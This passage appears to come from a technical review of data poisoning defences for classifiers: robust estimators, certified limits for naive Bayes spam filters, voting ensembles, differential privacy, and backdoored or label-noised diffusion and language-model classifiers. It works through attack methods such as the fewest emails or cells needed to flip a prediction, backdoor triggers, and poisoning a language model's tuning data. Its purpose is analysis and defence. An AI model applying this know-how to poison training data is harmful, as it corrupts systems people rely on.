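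With ResNet and 60 per cent wrong labels, the full method also raised accuracy from 27.6 to 48.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 61.2 to 80.5 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On clean labels it usually lost little accuracy, though DenseNet's fell 3 points on CIFAR-100.

MCD works well when label errors are spread evenly, because each class's outliers are then scattered over many other classes. This is why it can help even when 60 per cent of labels are wrong and at least a fifth of the half it keeps must be mislabelled. Errors that all come from one class form a compact group instead. When Lee and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of labels to one specific other class, the full method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 58.1 to 61.6 per cent for ResNet but from 56.3 to 86.4 per cent for DenseNet, so the outcome depends heavily on how the network arranges its features.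 When the wrong labels came from a weak classifier that made plausible mistakes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only about one or two points.

Lee and colleagues prove that MCD recovers the correct means in very large samples, assuming that the mislabelled examples are more widely scattered than the genuine ones. An attacker can violate that assumption, as in the example with 40 per cent of a class at one point. The proof also treats the half of the examples that MCD selects as a random mixture of clean and mislabelled ones, although MCD selects them for compactness. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but none of them includes an attacker who chooses the poison to harm the classifier.

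### Limiting an example's influence on word counts

Medians are of little use for naive Bayes with present-or-absent features. The median is 0 for a word that appears in 2 per cent of emails and also for one that appears in 40 per cent. An alternative is to split the class into groups and take the median of a word's share across the groups, but it is hard to choose a good group size. With groups of 25 emails, the possible shares are 0, 4, 8 per cent and so on, which is too coarse for a word that appears in 2 per cent. Larger groups give finer shares, but there are fewer of them, so a small number of poisoned emails can contaminate most of the groups.

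A simpler step is to limit how much each email can add. Present-or-absent features already do this. In a word-count model, the defender can give every email the same total weight by dividing its counts by its length. With the ten 500-word attack emails from earlier, this cuts the rise in the log share of "agenda" from 2.35 to 1.00. The defender can also cap the number of emails counted from each sender. These limits don't stop a dictionary email from adding one count to almost every word.

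Diakonikolas and colleagues extended their 2016 filter to binary product distributions, which naive Bayes assumes within each class when features are either present or absent. The fitted distribution is within a total variation distance of order √(ε log 1/ε) of the true one. If no feature is almost always present or almost always absent, the bound improves to order ε√(log 1/ε). Most words are absent from most emails, so only the weaker bound applies to text. The theorem also requires on the order of d⁶/ε³ examples, which is far too many for a real vocabulary, although they say that they did not try to minimise this number and that similar methods can do much better.

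The filter detects poison by finding words that occur together too often. In the small spam filter, the ten poisoned emails raise the share of spam containing "meeting" to 10.9 per cent, and do the same for "agenda". If the words occurred independently within spam, as naive Bayes assumes, about 1.2 per cent of spam would contain both. At least 9.1 per cent does, which is a clear sign of poison if that assumption holds.

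Legitimate text also violates the independence assumption. If "meeting" and "agenda" each appear in 40 per cent of legitimate mail and always occur together, 40 per cent of that mail contains both, whereas independence predicts 16 per cent. The filter could therefore mistake ordinary office mail for an attack. Naive Bayes often classifies well even when its independence assumption is false, but a robust estimator that uses the assumption to detect poison may not detect it reliably.

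### When most of a class is poison

All of these estimators treat the majority as genuine. If 60 per cent of the first class sits at 3, both the median and MCD give 3, whereas the mean gives 1.8. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked with poison making up only 2 per cent of the spam class, well below half. The attack of Miller and colleagues rapidly damaged naive Bayes only when poison exceeded 71 per cent of the spam class, so a robust estimate would fail at the poison levels where it was first needed.

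Most of the examples in a class can also be mislabelled when the overall noise is moderate. In the earlier example from Cannings and colleagues, 30 per cent of all labels are wrong, but 79 per cent of the examples labelled as the rare class belong to the common one. On the first feature, the rare class's true mean is +1 and the common class's is −1. The examples labelled rare have an ordinary mean of −0.59 and a median of −0.70, which is even further from +1.

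The same rule can also exclude unpoisoned examples that belong to a minority group. If a spam class is 60 per cent pharmacy advertisements and 40 per cent fake invoices, MCD may describe only the advertisements, leaving the filter with no model of the invoices. A mixture model could describe both kinds.

Even when more than half of a class's training examples are poisoned, an estimator can return a short list of candidate estimates, at least one of them close to the truth. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an algorithm by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant that does this. A few trusted examples of the class would be enough to choose between candidates that are far apart.

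## Certifying how much poisoning a prediction withstands

Robust estimators limit how far poison can move a fitted model. A certificate proves that no permitted change to the training data, up to a stated size, alters a given prediction, such as a spam filter's decision to let an important email through. Unlike the damage bound for distance filters, which covered average loss over many inputs, a certificate covers one input at a time.

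*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) defines a prediction as robust if every training set the attacker could have produced leads to the same label. Checking every set is infeasible. In one of the paper's experiments, on handwritten 1s and 7s, it would have meant training on about 10⁴³² datasets. Naive Bayes makes this enumeration unnecessary because its score depends on the training data only through a few counts, and one can work out the worst counts the attacker could cause without listing the datasets.

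### The smallest attack on the small spam filter

Take the email with "meeting", "agenda" and "prize", and the filter fitted on 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails. Suppose the attacker may add emails with any words he likes, all labelled as spam, and may do nothing else. Define a class's support for the email as the size of the class multiplied by the share of its emails that contain each of the three words:

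legitimate: 100 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.32

spam: 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.012

The filter chooses the class with more support, and the logarithm of the ratio is the familiar score of +3.28. If the attacker adds M emails that contain all three words, the legitimate support stays at 0.32 and the spam support becomes

(100 + M) × (2 + M)/(100 + M) × (2 + M)/(100 + M) × (30 + M)/(100 + M)

| Added emails | Spam support | Decision |
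|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | legitimate |
| 4 | 0.113 | legitimate |
| 7 | 0.262 | legitimate |
| 8 | 0.326 | spam |

The table therefore gives a certified limit of 7, since no other seven emails could raise the spam support more. Every added email increases the size of the spam class by one, and including any of the three words also increases that word's count by one. Leaving a word out would therefore give it a lower share than including it. Each further email containing all three words also raises the spam support, so the attacker gains nothing by sending fewer. The earlier attack, which left out "prize", needed all ten of its emails, since nine would have raised the spam support only to 0.306.

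The same calculation works for any number of words. If the spam class has N emails, of which nⱼ contain word j, the limit is the largest M for which

(N + M) × the product of (nⱼ + M)/(N + M) over the email's words

is still below the legitimate support. With add-one smoothing the limit rises from 7 to 9.

The limit depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can relabel legitimate emails as spam needs to relabel only two, because only two legitimate emails contain "prize". Relabeling both reduces the word's share in legitimate mail to zero, and with it the support for the legitimate class. For LDA with one feature, fixed equal priors and no bound on the feature, the limit is zero, since a single added example can move a class mean as far as the attacker wants.

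These limits assume that the filter was fitted on clean data. With embedded poisoning, the defender must check whether removing some training examples would change the prediction. If the eight attack emails are already in the training set, the filter blocks the email but would let it through if any one of the eight were removed. A defender who suspects even one planted spam email therefore cannot certify the decision to block.

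A certified prediction can also be wrong. The disguised "prize" spam from the first section contains the same three words, so the filter's mistake has the same certificate, and seven added emails would not correct it. The certificate also does not cover changes to the incoming message. Other certificates do, but they assume the trained model is fixed. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, poisoned the training data of image classifiers and reduced the average size of the change certified for one class by more than 30 per cent.

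### Missing values in the training data

In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) certify predictions when some cells of the training table are missing. A cell is the value of one feature for one training example, such as whether a given email contains "prize". Each missing cell could hold any value that the feature takes elsewhere in the table. A prediction is certified if naive Bayes gives the same label however the missing cells are filled in.

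For each class, the method calculates the lowest support by assuming that every missing cell disagrees with the input being classified, and the highest support by assuming that every missing cell agrees with it. If one class's lowest support exceeds the highest support of every other class, the method certifies the prediction.

Suppose that in the small filter five spam emails have an unreadable cell for "meeting", five for "agenda" and five for "prize", on top of the 2, 2 and 30 emails known to contain the words. The spam support is then at least 0.012 and at most

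100 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.35 = 0.17

No legitimate cells are missing, so the legitimate support is exactly 0.32 and the email is certified as legitimate. With ten unreadable cells per word, the spam support could be as high as 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.58, which exceeds 0.32, so the email can no longer be certified.

The test is exact, meaning that if it fails, some way of filling in the missing cells changes the label. This holds because naive Bayes fits each class separately. The missing cells of spam emails affect only the spam support, and those of legitimate emails affect only the legitimate support, so both worst cases can occur in the same completed table. The argument would not work for LDA, because its classes share a covariance matrix. Ramoni and Sebastiani had already studied the comparison of lowest and highest support in *Robust Bayes classifiers* (2001), as Bian and colleagues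 acknowledge.

With n training examples, d features and m classes, the test takes time proportional to nd + md, the same order as fitting naive Bayes and classifying the input once. The new contribution is an index of the counts that different inputs can share. With this index, certifying k inputs takes time proportional to nd + kmd, because each input no longer needs its own pass through the training data.

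Bian and colleagues tried this on ten public datasets of 918 to 568,630 rows, cutting numerical features into five bins and deleting between 20 and 80 per cent of the cells at random. For 16 inputs, the indexed version was between 10 and almost 20 times as fast as running the older test on each input. Its running time hardly depended on how many cells were missing. They report the speed of the test but not how many predictions it certified.

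They also compared it with filling in the table at random 100 times and checking whether the label ever changed. Random sampling was slower, and it can make a prediction look robust when it isn't. For example, when the small filter has ten unreadable cells per word, only about 1 per cent of the possible fillings cause the email to be labelled spam, so a sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

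### The fewest cells an attacker must change

A missing cell could hold whatever value an attacker would have chosen. Finding the fewest cells whose loss would destroy a certificate is therefore the same problem as finding the fewest cells an attacker must overwrite to change the label. For one input, Bian and colleagues solve it with a greedy search, which considers two kinds of change for each rival class:

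- Raise the rival's support by making one more of its examples agree with the input, always on the feature with the lowest count.
- Lower the support of the predicted class by making one of its examples disagree, again on the feature with the lowest count.

Both kinds of change should target the lowest count, because changing it by one makes the largest proportional difference. Each further change of the first kind narrows the gap between the supports by at least as much as the one before, while each change of the second kind narrows it by the same amount. Mixing the two therefore never takes fewer changes than using the better one alone, so the search tries each separately and keeps the shorter attack. Its running time is proportional to nmd.

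In the small filter, an attacker must change 17 cells, split between "meeting" and "agenda", to raise the spam support above 0.32. Lowering the legitimate support takes only two changes, to the cells for "prize" in the two legitimate emails that contain it. The smallest attack therefore changes two cells, and the certified limit is one.

That low number depends on a zero count producing a zero probability, which happens because Bian and colleagues use raw proportions. Add-one smoothing prevents this, but the rule against mixing the two kinds of change then no longer holds. An attacker must change 20 cells using only the first kind or 37 using only the second, but only 11 by erasing both legitimate uses of "prize" and then adding nine words to spam emails. A defender can still find the exact minimum by trying every split between the two kinds.

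The next table gives the certified limit for the same email under each threat.

| Permitted change | Raw proportions | Add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Add emails labelled as spam | 7 emails | 9 emails |
| Relabel legitimate emails as spam | 1 email | at least 3 emails |
| Overwrite single cells | 1 cell | 10 cells |

Smoothing helps in every row, and it helps most against changes to cells. The entry "at least 3" is a lower bound because the exact limit depends on which words occur together in the legitimate emails, and the word counts don't record that.

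In the ten datasets, the greedy search needed to change fewer cells than two random methods did, as guaranteed by its optimality for a single input. Bian and colleagues describe the share of cells it changed as often low and conclude that naive Bayes is sensitive to data quality, but they also say that the number of cells was not small. A small share of a large table can still be many cells. The largest table has about 14 million training cells, so 0.1 per cent would be about 14,000. The fitness-club data were much easier to attack than the wine-quality data.

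The problem becomes hard when the attacker wants to undermine several predictions with as few cells as possible. Bian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for data with at least three features, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is hard because one cell can affect many inputs. If ten incoming emails contain "prize", erasing the word from the legitimate class weakens all ten predictions, and the attacker has to find the smallest set of words that covers every target. The proof shows that this is as hard as the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network that touch every link.

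This hardness offers little protection, because an attacker can still succeed by running the single-input search on each target and combining the results, though this may change more cells than necessary. The defender can still check quickly whether each of many predictions is certified for a given pattern of missing cells.

### Voting among separately trained models

Few classifiers are simple enough for such calculations. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works with any of them. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part without regard to the other examples, so adding or deleting an example affects only one model. Each model an attacker controls can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The certified number of additions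 and deletions is therefore

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small correction for ties. If 80 of 100 filters vote "legitimate", 20 vote "spam" and ties count as legitimate, the limit is 30. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one addition, so it can use up two.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10. A variant for label flipping assigns examples to parts without using their labels, so each flip affects only one model.

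The guarantee covers any added example with any label. It doesn't require the examples to be independent, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out, so batches of near-identical spam do not invalidate it.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. If the small filter's 200 emails were split into 20 parts, at least 18 of the parts would have no spam email containing "meeting". Using more parts gives more votes but makes each vote less accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that a similar limit holds in general. If accurate prediction needs n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For a classifier that needs 500 clean emails and a training set of 10,000, the limit is about 20 poisoned emails, up to a constant factor. If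 the conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient classifier is close to the best possible defence, which may favour naive Bayes because it needs little data.

Other versions let the models' training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cuts the training set into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate for bagging that covers modified, deleted and inserted examples. The exact probability that a model trained on a random sample votes for each class is hard to compute, so the method uses bounds on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) accordingly describes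 bagging's guarantees as probabilistic.

### What voting certificates leave out

The vote-counting formula assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a model's vote, which is far too pessimistic for naive Bayes. Suppose a filter has five times as much data as the small one, with the same word shares. Overturning its decision on the three-word email takes 40 spam-labelled emails, so its limit is 39. If the data is instead split into five parts that each match the small filter's data, all five filters vote "legitimate", and the formula gives a limit of 2. But the attacker must overturn three filters, each of which takes eight emails, so the true limit against this threat is 23. Splitting the data therefore lowers the limit from 39 to 23. The further drop to 2 comes mostly from treating each filter as a black box, though the formula's limit also covers more kinds of attack.

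Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found both effects in neural networks. For each model in a vote, they calculate how many label flips it would take to change its prediction to each other class, then find the combination that overturns the majority with the fewest flips. The next table shows how many flips half of the correctly classified test images withstood.

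| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

Those results are for strongly regularised models, meaning models whose training holds down the influence of individual examples. With weak regularisation, more parts helped.

A single model trained on all the data often did better still. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, 2 per cent of the training labels, whereas Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 in their evaluation. They measure this by certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and provably keeps right. This is a better summary than the number of certificates because it excludes certified mistakes.

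Their single-model certificate is quick to compute for much the same reason as the one for naive Bayes. With strong enough regularisation, a kind of support vector machine reduces to a weighted vote of the training labels, and the labels do not affect the weights. For two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the most influential labels first. The equivalence to neural networks is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The certificates also cover only flipped labels, so the inputs must be trustworthy.

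Voting can protect far better in practice than its certificate guarantees. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10 per cent of a language model's tuning data to insert a chosen topic or name into its answers. The attack succeeded between 9 and 47 per cent of the time against a single model, depending on the target and the settings, and at most 3 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models. By the formula above, a vote of 20 can certify at most ten changes. But the paper used an existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

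### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect people's data by making a trained model nearly independent of any one person's contribution. A randomised training method has this property at level ε if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing k examples then multiplies it by at most e^(kε), whatever the examples contain. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this to prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing k examples, and hence a lower bound on the number needed to reach a given goal.

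Suppose that, on clean data, such a method has a 1 per cent probability of producing a filter that blocks the three-word email. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes ten training emails can raise that probability to at most 2.7 per cent. With 40 emails, the bound is 55 per cent, which is practically useless. With ε = 1, the bound reaches 55 per cent after only four emails. The bound applies to the random training process, so the one filter the defender actually trained may still block the email.

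The privacy comes from random noise, which reduces accuracy. For naive Bayes, a standard method adds noise to each count in proportion to the number of counts that one email can change. In the small filter, adding an email changes at most four counts, three for the words and one for the class size. With ε = 1, the noise in each count then averages 4 in size, twice the number of spam emails that contain "meeting". At ε = 0.1, it averages 40. With a hundred times as much mail, noise of 4 would hardly matter. But an ordinary email changes hundreds of counts and a dictionary email tens of thousands, so the defender would also have to cap the number of words counted per email.

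For neural networks, the usual method limits the size of each example's gradient during training and adds noise to the result. A survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), cites experiments in which this defended against poisoning. But it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced a clean-label attack on image classifiers, reports that validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 per cent when the defence was strong enough to reduce the attack's success rate below 15 per cent.

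The best method depends on the classifier. For naive Bayes, a defender should try the direct calculation first, because it leaves the classifier unchanged and so doesn't reduce its accuracy. Voting and differential privacy cover wider classes of attack, but they replace the classifier with one that is usually less accurate.

### Targeted label changes for linear classifiers

The quick calculations for naive Bayes may seem to conflict with a recent hardness result. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, November 2025) studies an attacker who changes training labels to get one input classified as he wishes. It defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the input the attacker's label. Computing this number is NP-complete, again by a reduction from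 vertex cover.

They therefore calculate a range. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly on each and add up the answers. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target input with the attacker's label, train a linear classifier on the enlarged set and count the original examples it gets wrong. Relabelling those examples would make the classifier fit perfectly.

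Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 to about 31 per cent of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker, and in 11 of the 15 datasets they averaged less than one label. For the census data, with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542, which leaves a wide range for the true number.

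A large robustness value does not necessarily mean that a classifier is hard to poison. The definition requires a perfect fit, so it also counts labels that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. On film reviews represented by word counts, the upper bound averaged a quarter of the training labels, and many of those may belong to reviews that no linear rule classifies correctly. The perfect-fit requirement may also help to explain an odd drop in average robustness on 13 of the 15 datasets after nearest-neighbour relabelling by the method of Paudice and colleagues. Relabelling makes the data easier to fit, which lowers the count even if the classifier is no easier to attack. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that their measure may not match the nearest-neighbour structure of the data.

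The hardness result is compatible with the algorithms for naive Bayes because it concerns a different question. Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only that the victim will use some linear classifier, so they have to search over all possible weights. Naive Bayes with present-or-absent features is also linear, but a simple formula determines its weights from the training data. Someone who knows this formula only has to search for the worst counts.

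For the same reason, their lower bound is not a certificate for naive Bayes, which does not have to fit every training label and may change its prediction after fewer flips. The permitted changes differ too, because Bian and colleagues let the attacker alter one cell at a time. Their greedy search can therefore choose the best word for each change, but it does not cover label flips, which move all of an email's words from one class to the other together.

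## Neural generative classifiers trained on poisoned data

Word counts and single Gaussians allow exact calculations but describe photographs and long texts poorly, so newer generative classifiers use a neural network for the class-conditional distribution. These classifiers still apply Bayes' rule, but their likelihood has no simple formula, so nobody can work out by hand how one poisoned example changes it.

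### Three ways to get a likelihood from a network

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each input by a short list of hidden numbers, z. One network, the decoder, turns z and a label into a distribution over inputs. Another, the encoder, estimates which values of z could have produced a given input. The likelihood of an input is an average over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute exactly. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, draw ten values of z from the encoder for each class and use

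P(x, c) ≈ the average of P(x, z, c) / q(z | x, c)

where q is the encoder's distribution. Dividing by q corrects for having drawn z from the encoder instead of from the model itself. The class with the largest result wins.

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. To classify an image, the program adds random noise to it, gives the network the noisy image and a candidate label, and measures the squared error of the network's noise prediction. It repeats this with several draws of noise for every label. With equal priors, it chooses the label with the lowest average error, as a proxy for the highest log-likelihood. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. In *DELTA*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that only intermediate amounts of noise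 separate the classes well, because a slightly noisy image is easy to restore under any label and a very noisy one gives unreliable errors. Concentrating on the useful range made classification 27.5 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

A language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) train one with a label marker in front of each text. To classify a new text, they score it under each label by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. Naive Bayes also adds up log-probabilities, but in a language model each one depends on the earlier words, so "agenda" need not count as new evidence if it always follows "meeting".

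In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also test a version that puts the label after the text and needs only one pass. That version predicts the label from the text, so its classification rule is discriminative even though the network can generate text.

### One shared network and a separate place for poison

Naive Bayes estimates word frequencies separately for each class, so adding spam to the training data does not change the estimates for legitimate mail. A typical diffusion or language-model classifier uses one network for all classes and takes the label as an input. Poisoned examples in one class can therefore affect the others, because training on them adjusts shared weights.

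In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) poisoned one class of CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10 per cent and measured the quality of the images that a diffusion model generated for the other classes. On a standard measure, where lower is better, the model scored 5.9 after clean training and 5.5 or 6.0 after poisoning, depending on the attack. The effect on the other classes was small in this case, though image quality is only indirect evidence about classification.

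A flexible model can also fit the poison separately instead of averaging it into the class. In the earlier LDA example, 53 poisoned points at 40 moved the boundary between classes centred at 0 and 4 from 2 to about 4. A model that learned the poisoned distribution exactly would put a small separate peak at 40 and leave the boundary at 2. Genuine examples make up only 95 per cent of the poisoned first class, which lowers their likelihood by 5 per cent. The boundary stays in place because the poison also raises the class's prior count by the same factor, which cancels this reduction.

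The same flexibility makes a perfect model easy to backdoor. Suppose the poison consists of photographs of dogs with a small square in the corner, labelled "deer", and no genuine photograph contains the square. A perfect model gives a dog with a square some likelihood under "deer" and practically none under "dog", so it classifies the image as "deer" even if only a tiny share of the deer class is poisoned. A model can therefore resist the backdoor only if it fails to learn the poison fully.

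Random label flips instead shrink the gap between the log-likelihoods of the right and wrong labels. If 40 per cent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 60 per cent of the images in each class still have the correct label, and 4.4 per cent have each wrong one. A perfect model would still choose correctly, but its log-likelihoods for the right and wrong labels would differ by only log(60/4.4) = 2.6, however clear the image. A real diffusion classifier estimates that difference from thousands of pixel values and a limited number of noise draws, so a small error in the estimate can change the predicted class.

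The exact certificates for naive Bayes have no obvious counterpart for neural generative classifiers. Voting among separately trained models would still work, but training them would take a lot of compute, since Pan and colleagues needed about a day on four graphics processors for each diffusion model they trained.

### Robustness to altered inputs

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested VAE classifiers against evasion, in which an attacker alters images after training. Every classifier was more than 98 per cent accurate on clean handwritten digits. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 29.7 per cent for the most robust of four generative designs and to between 2.3 and 7.4 per cent for the other three. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.05, the four designs were between 67 and 84 per cent accurate. They used only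 these two classes of photograph because two of the designs scored below 50 per cent on the full, clean CIFAR-10. They found the generative designs generally more robust than comparable discriminative ones.

These results do not establish resistance to poisoning. The experiment was based on the idea that an altered image lies far from the genuine images of the wrong class, so a good model of that class will give it a low likelihood. This holds only if the model was fitted to clean data. A poisoner puts altered images into the wrong class's training data, and the model then learns to treat them as ordinary members of that class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma warn that their results do not cover all attacks, and mention naive Bayes spam filters as a generative method known to be fragile.

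### Spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the CelebA dataset of celebrity portraits, very few men have blond hair, so a classifier can partly predict hair colour from gender. A backdoor trigger is a spurious feature planted by an attacker, so research on accidental spurious features may be relevant to poisoning.

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with known spurious features. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without using knowledge of which features were spurious. Depending on the dataset, the table gives accuracy on the group for which the spurious feature is most misleading, on data from a new source, or, for the satellite images, on the worst group in new data.

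| Task | Standard discriminative training | Best discriminative method tested | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (Waterbirds) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

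The generative classifier came first on all five datasets, though its margin on CelebA was negligible. On ordinary test data, it did worse than standard training on two of them. On the toxic comments, its accuracy was 79.8 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for standard training.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the training objectives. Once a discriminative model can label most examples correctly from the spurious feature, its loss is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative model has to account for the whole input, so it keeps learning the other features. Consistent with this, the size of the training updates from majority examples in the toxic comments soon fell towards zero for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. Adding a text-prediction task to the discriminative model left its accuracy on the worst group at about 35 per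 cent.

They also compared LDA with logistic regression on artificial data. A reliable feature averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A second feature takes one of two values and agrees with the class 90 per cent of the time, and about a thousand other features are noise. LDA needed as few as 16 examples to give the second feature almost no weight, while logistic regression needed thousands.

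Under the LDA formula with unlimited data, the reliable feature adds about 89 to the score of a typical example, while the 90 per cent feature adds or subtracts only 4.4, so LDA relies mainly on the reliable feature. This depends on how consistent the reliable feature is. If its standard deviation is 0.6, it adds only 5.6, and LDA misclassifies 37 per cent of the examples in which the 90 per cent feature indicates the wrong class. In the experiments with that standard deviation, LDA consistently did worse than logistic regression.

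A preference for consistent features offers little protection against a backdoor, because the trigger is perfectly consistent in the poisoned data. Suppose the data have the same reliable feature, and an attacker adds a trigger found in no genuine example to some examples of the −1 class and labels them +1, so that they make up 1 per cent of the examples with that label. With unlimited data and equal label counts, LDA gives the trigger about twice the weight of the reliable feature, because those weights fit the genuine and poisoned labels equally well. A new −1 example with the trigger then scores about +91, as high as a genuine member of the +1 class. LDA restricted to a diagonal covariance matrix would score the same example about −44 and classify it correctly, because it can't represent the link between the two features.

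There is also evidence that diffusion models can rely on spurious features. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) reports that guidance, a common technique for making samples follow their label more closely, made a model's output depend heavily on spurious correlations in the training data. The finding concerns generated samples, and the classification rule described above does not need guidance.

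### Wrong labels in diffusion models

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, describe diffusion models as far more fragile than discriminative classifiers under label noise. They made half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, trained a diffusion model, and used a separate classifier to check whether each generated image matched the requested label. The share that matched fell from 94.1 to 40.6 per cent. The accuracy of a discriminative network trained with half its labels wrong fell only from 95.3 to 85.4 per cent.

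The two numbers measure different things. If half of the images labelled "cat" show something else, a model that learns the training data perfectly will also produce something else half of the time when asked for a cat. Learning the mislabelled data accurately would therefore produce most of the drop to 40.6 per cent. The same model could still classify well with Bayes' rule, since the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Peng and Jin also found that the general quality of the generated images hardly changed, which suggests that the noise damaged the link between images and labels but left the model of the images themselves largely intact.

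Wu and colleagues measured classification directly. Their method, DELTA, treats the true label of each training image as unknown. It estimates the label from the diffusion model's own Bayes' rule probabilities, trains the model with those estimates as weights, and repeats both steps, much as EM does. The discriminative networks in the comparison had nearly the same number of parameters as the diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent label noise.

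| Wrong labels | Standard discriminative network | Best discriminative method for noisy labels | Diffusion without the reweighting | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over other classes | 67.2% | 86.5% | 80.2% | 88.6% |
| Moved to similar classes | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |

The model in the fourth column still has DELTA's classification loss, which includes a correction against memorising wrong labels, so its results are not clear evidence that a plain diffusion classifier resists label noise better than a standard network. The model's accuracy also rose early in training and then declined. The results show that a diffusion classifier can cope with heavy label noise if its training accounts for the noise.

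The theory behind DELTA assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Accidental errors may roughly satisfy this assumption, but an attacker can violate it, as in the earlier LDA example, where the attacker flipped every class 2 label in one region. No method that uses only the inputs and labels could be guaranteed to recover the true labels there. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) also trains on data with random and similar-class label errors, but its CIFAR experiments evaluate the generated images rather than classification.

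### A backdoored diffusion classifier

Pan and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier trained on data containing a backdoor. They put a small black-and-white square on CIFAR-10 images from other classes, labelled them "deer", and trained a diffusion model in the usual way. They used this model as a classifier and compared it with ResNet-18, a standard discriminative network. The attack succeeds when the classifier labels a test image with the square "deer".

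| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the deer class | ResNet-18, attack success | Diffusion classifier, attack success | Diffusion classifier without the largest 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8–9% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 31–33% | 100% | 97.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 47–50% | 100% | 98.6% | 45.7% |

(The second column gives ranges because the paper defines the rate once as a share of the whole training set and once as a share of the images outside the target class.)

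At the lowest poisoning rate, the diffusion classifier resisted more than a third of the attacks, but at a rate of 5 per cent it resisted almost none. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 95 per cent, slightly above ResNet-18's. These results fit the argument that a generative classifier resists a backdoor only to the extent that it has not fully learned the backdoor, though Pan and colleagues do not test this.

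The last column shows a simple repair, which drops the largest tenth of the errors. The poisoned model restores the square badly under any label except "deer", because it has rarely or never seen the square with those labels, and the resulting errors count against the true class. The repair removes much of this misleading evidence but lowers accuracy on clean images by about three to four points. It works because the square is small. A faint pattern over the whole image would spread the errors out, so dropping the largest tenth would presumably help less. The reported test of the diffusion classifier uses only the square, and the attack was not adapted to either the classifier or the repair.

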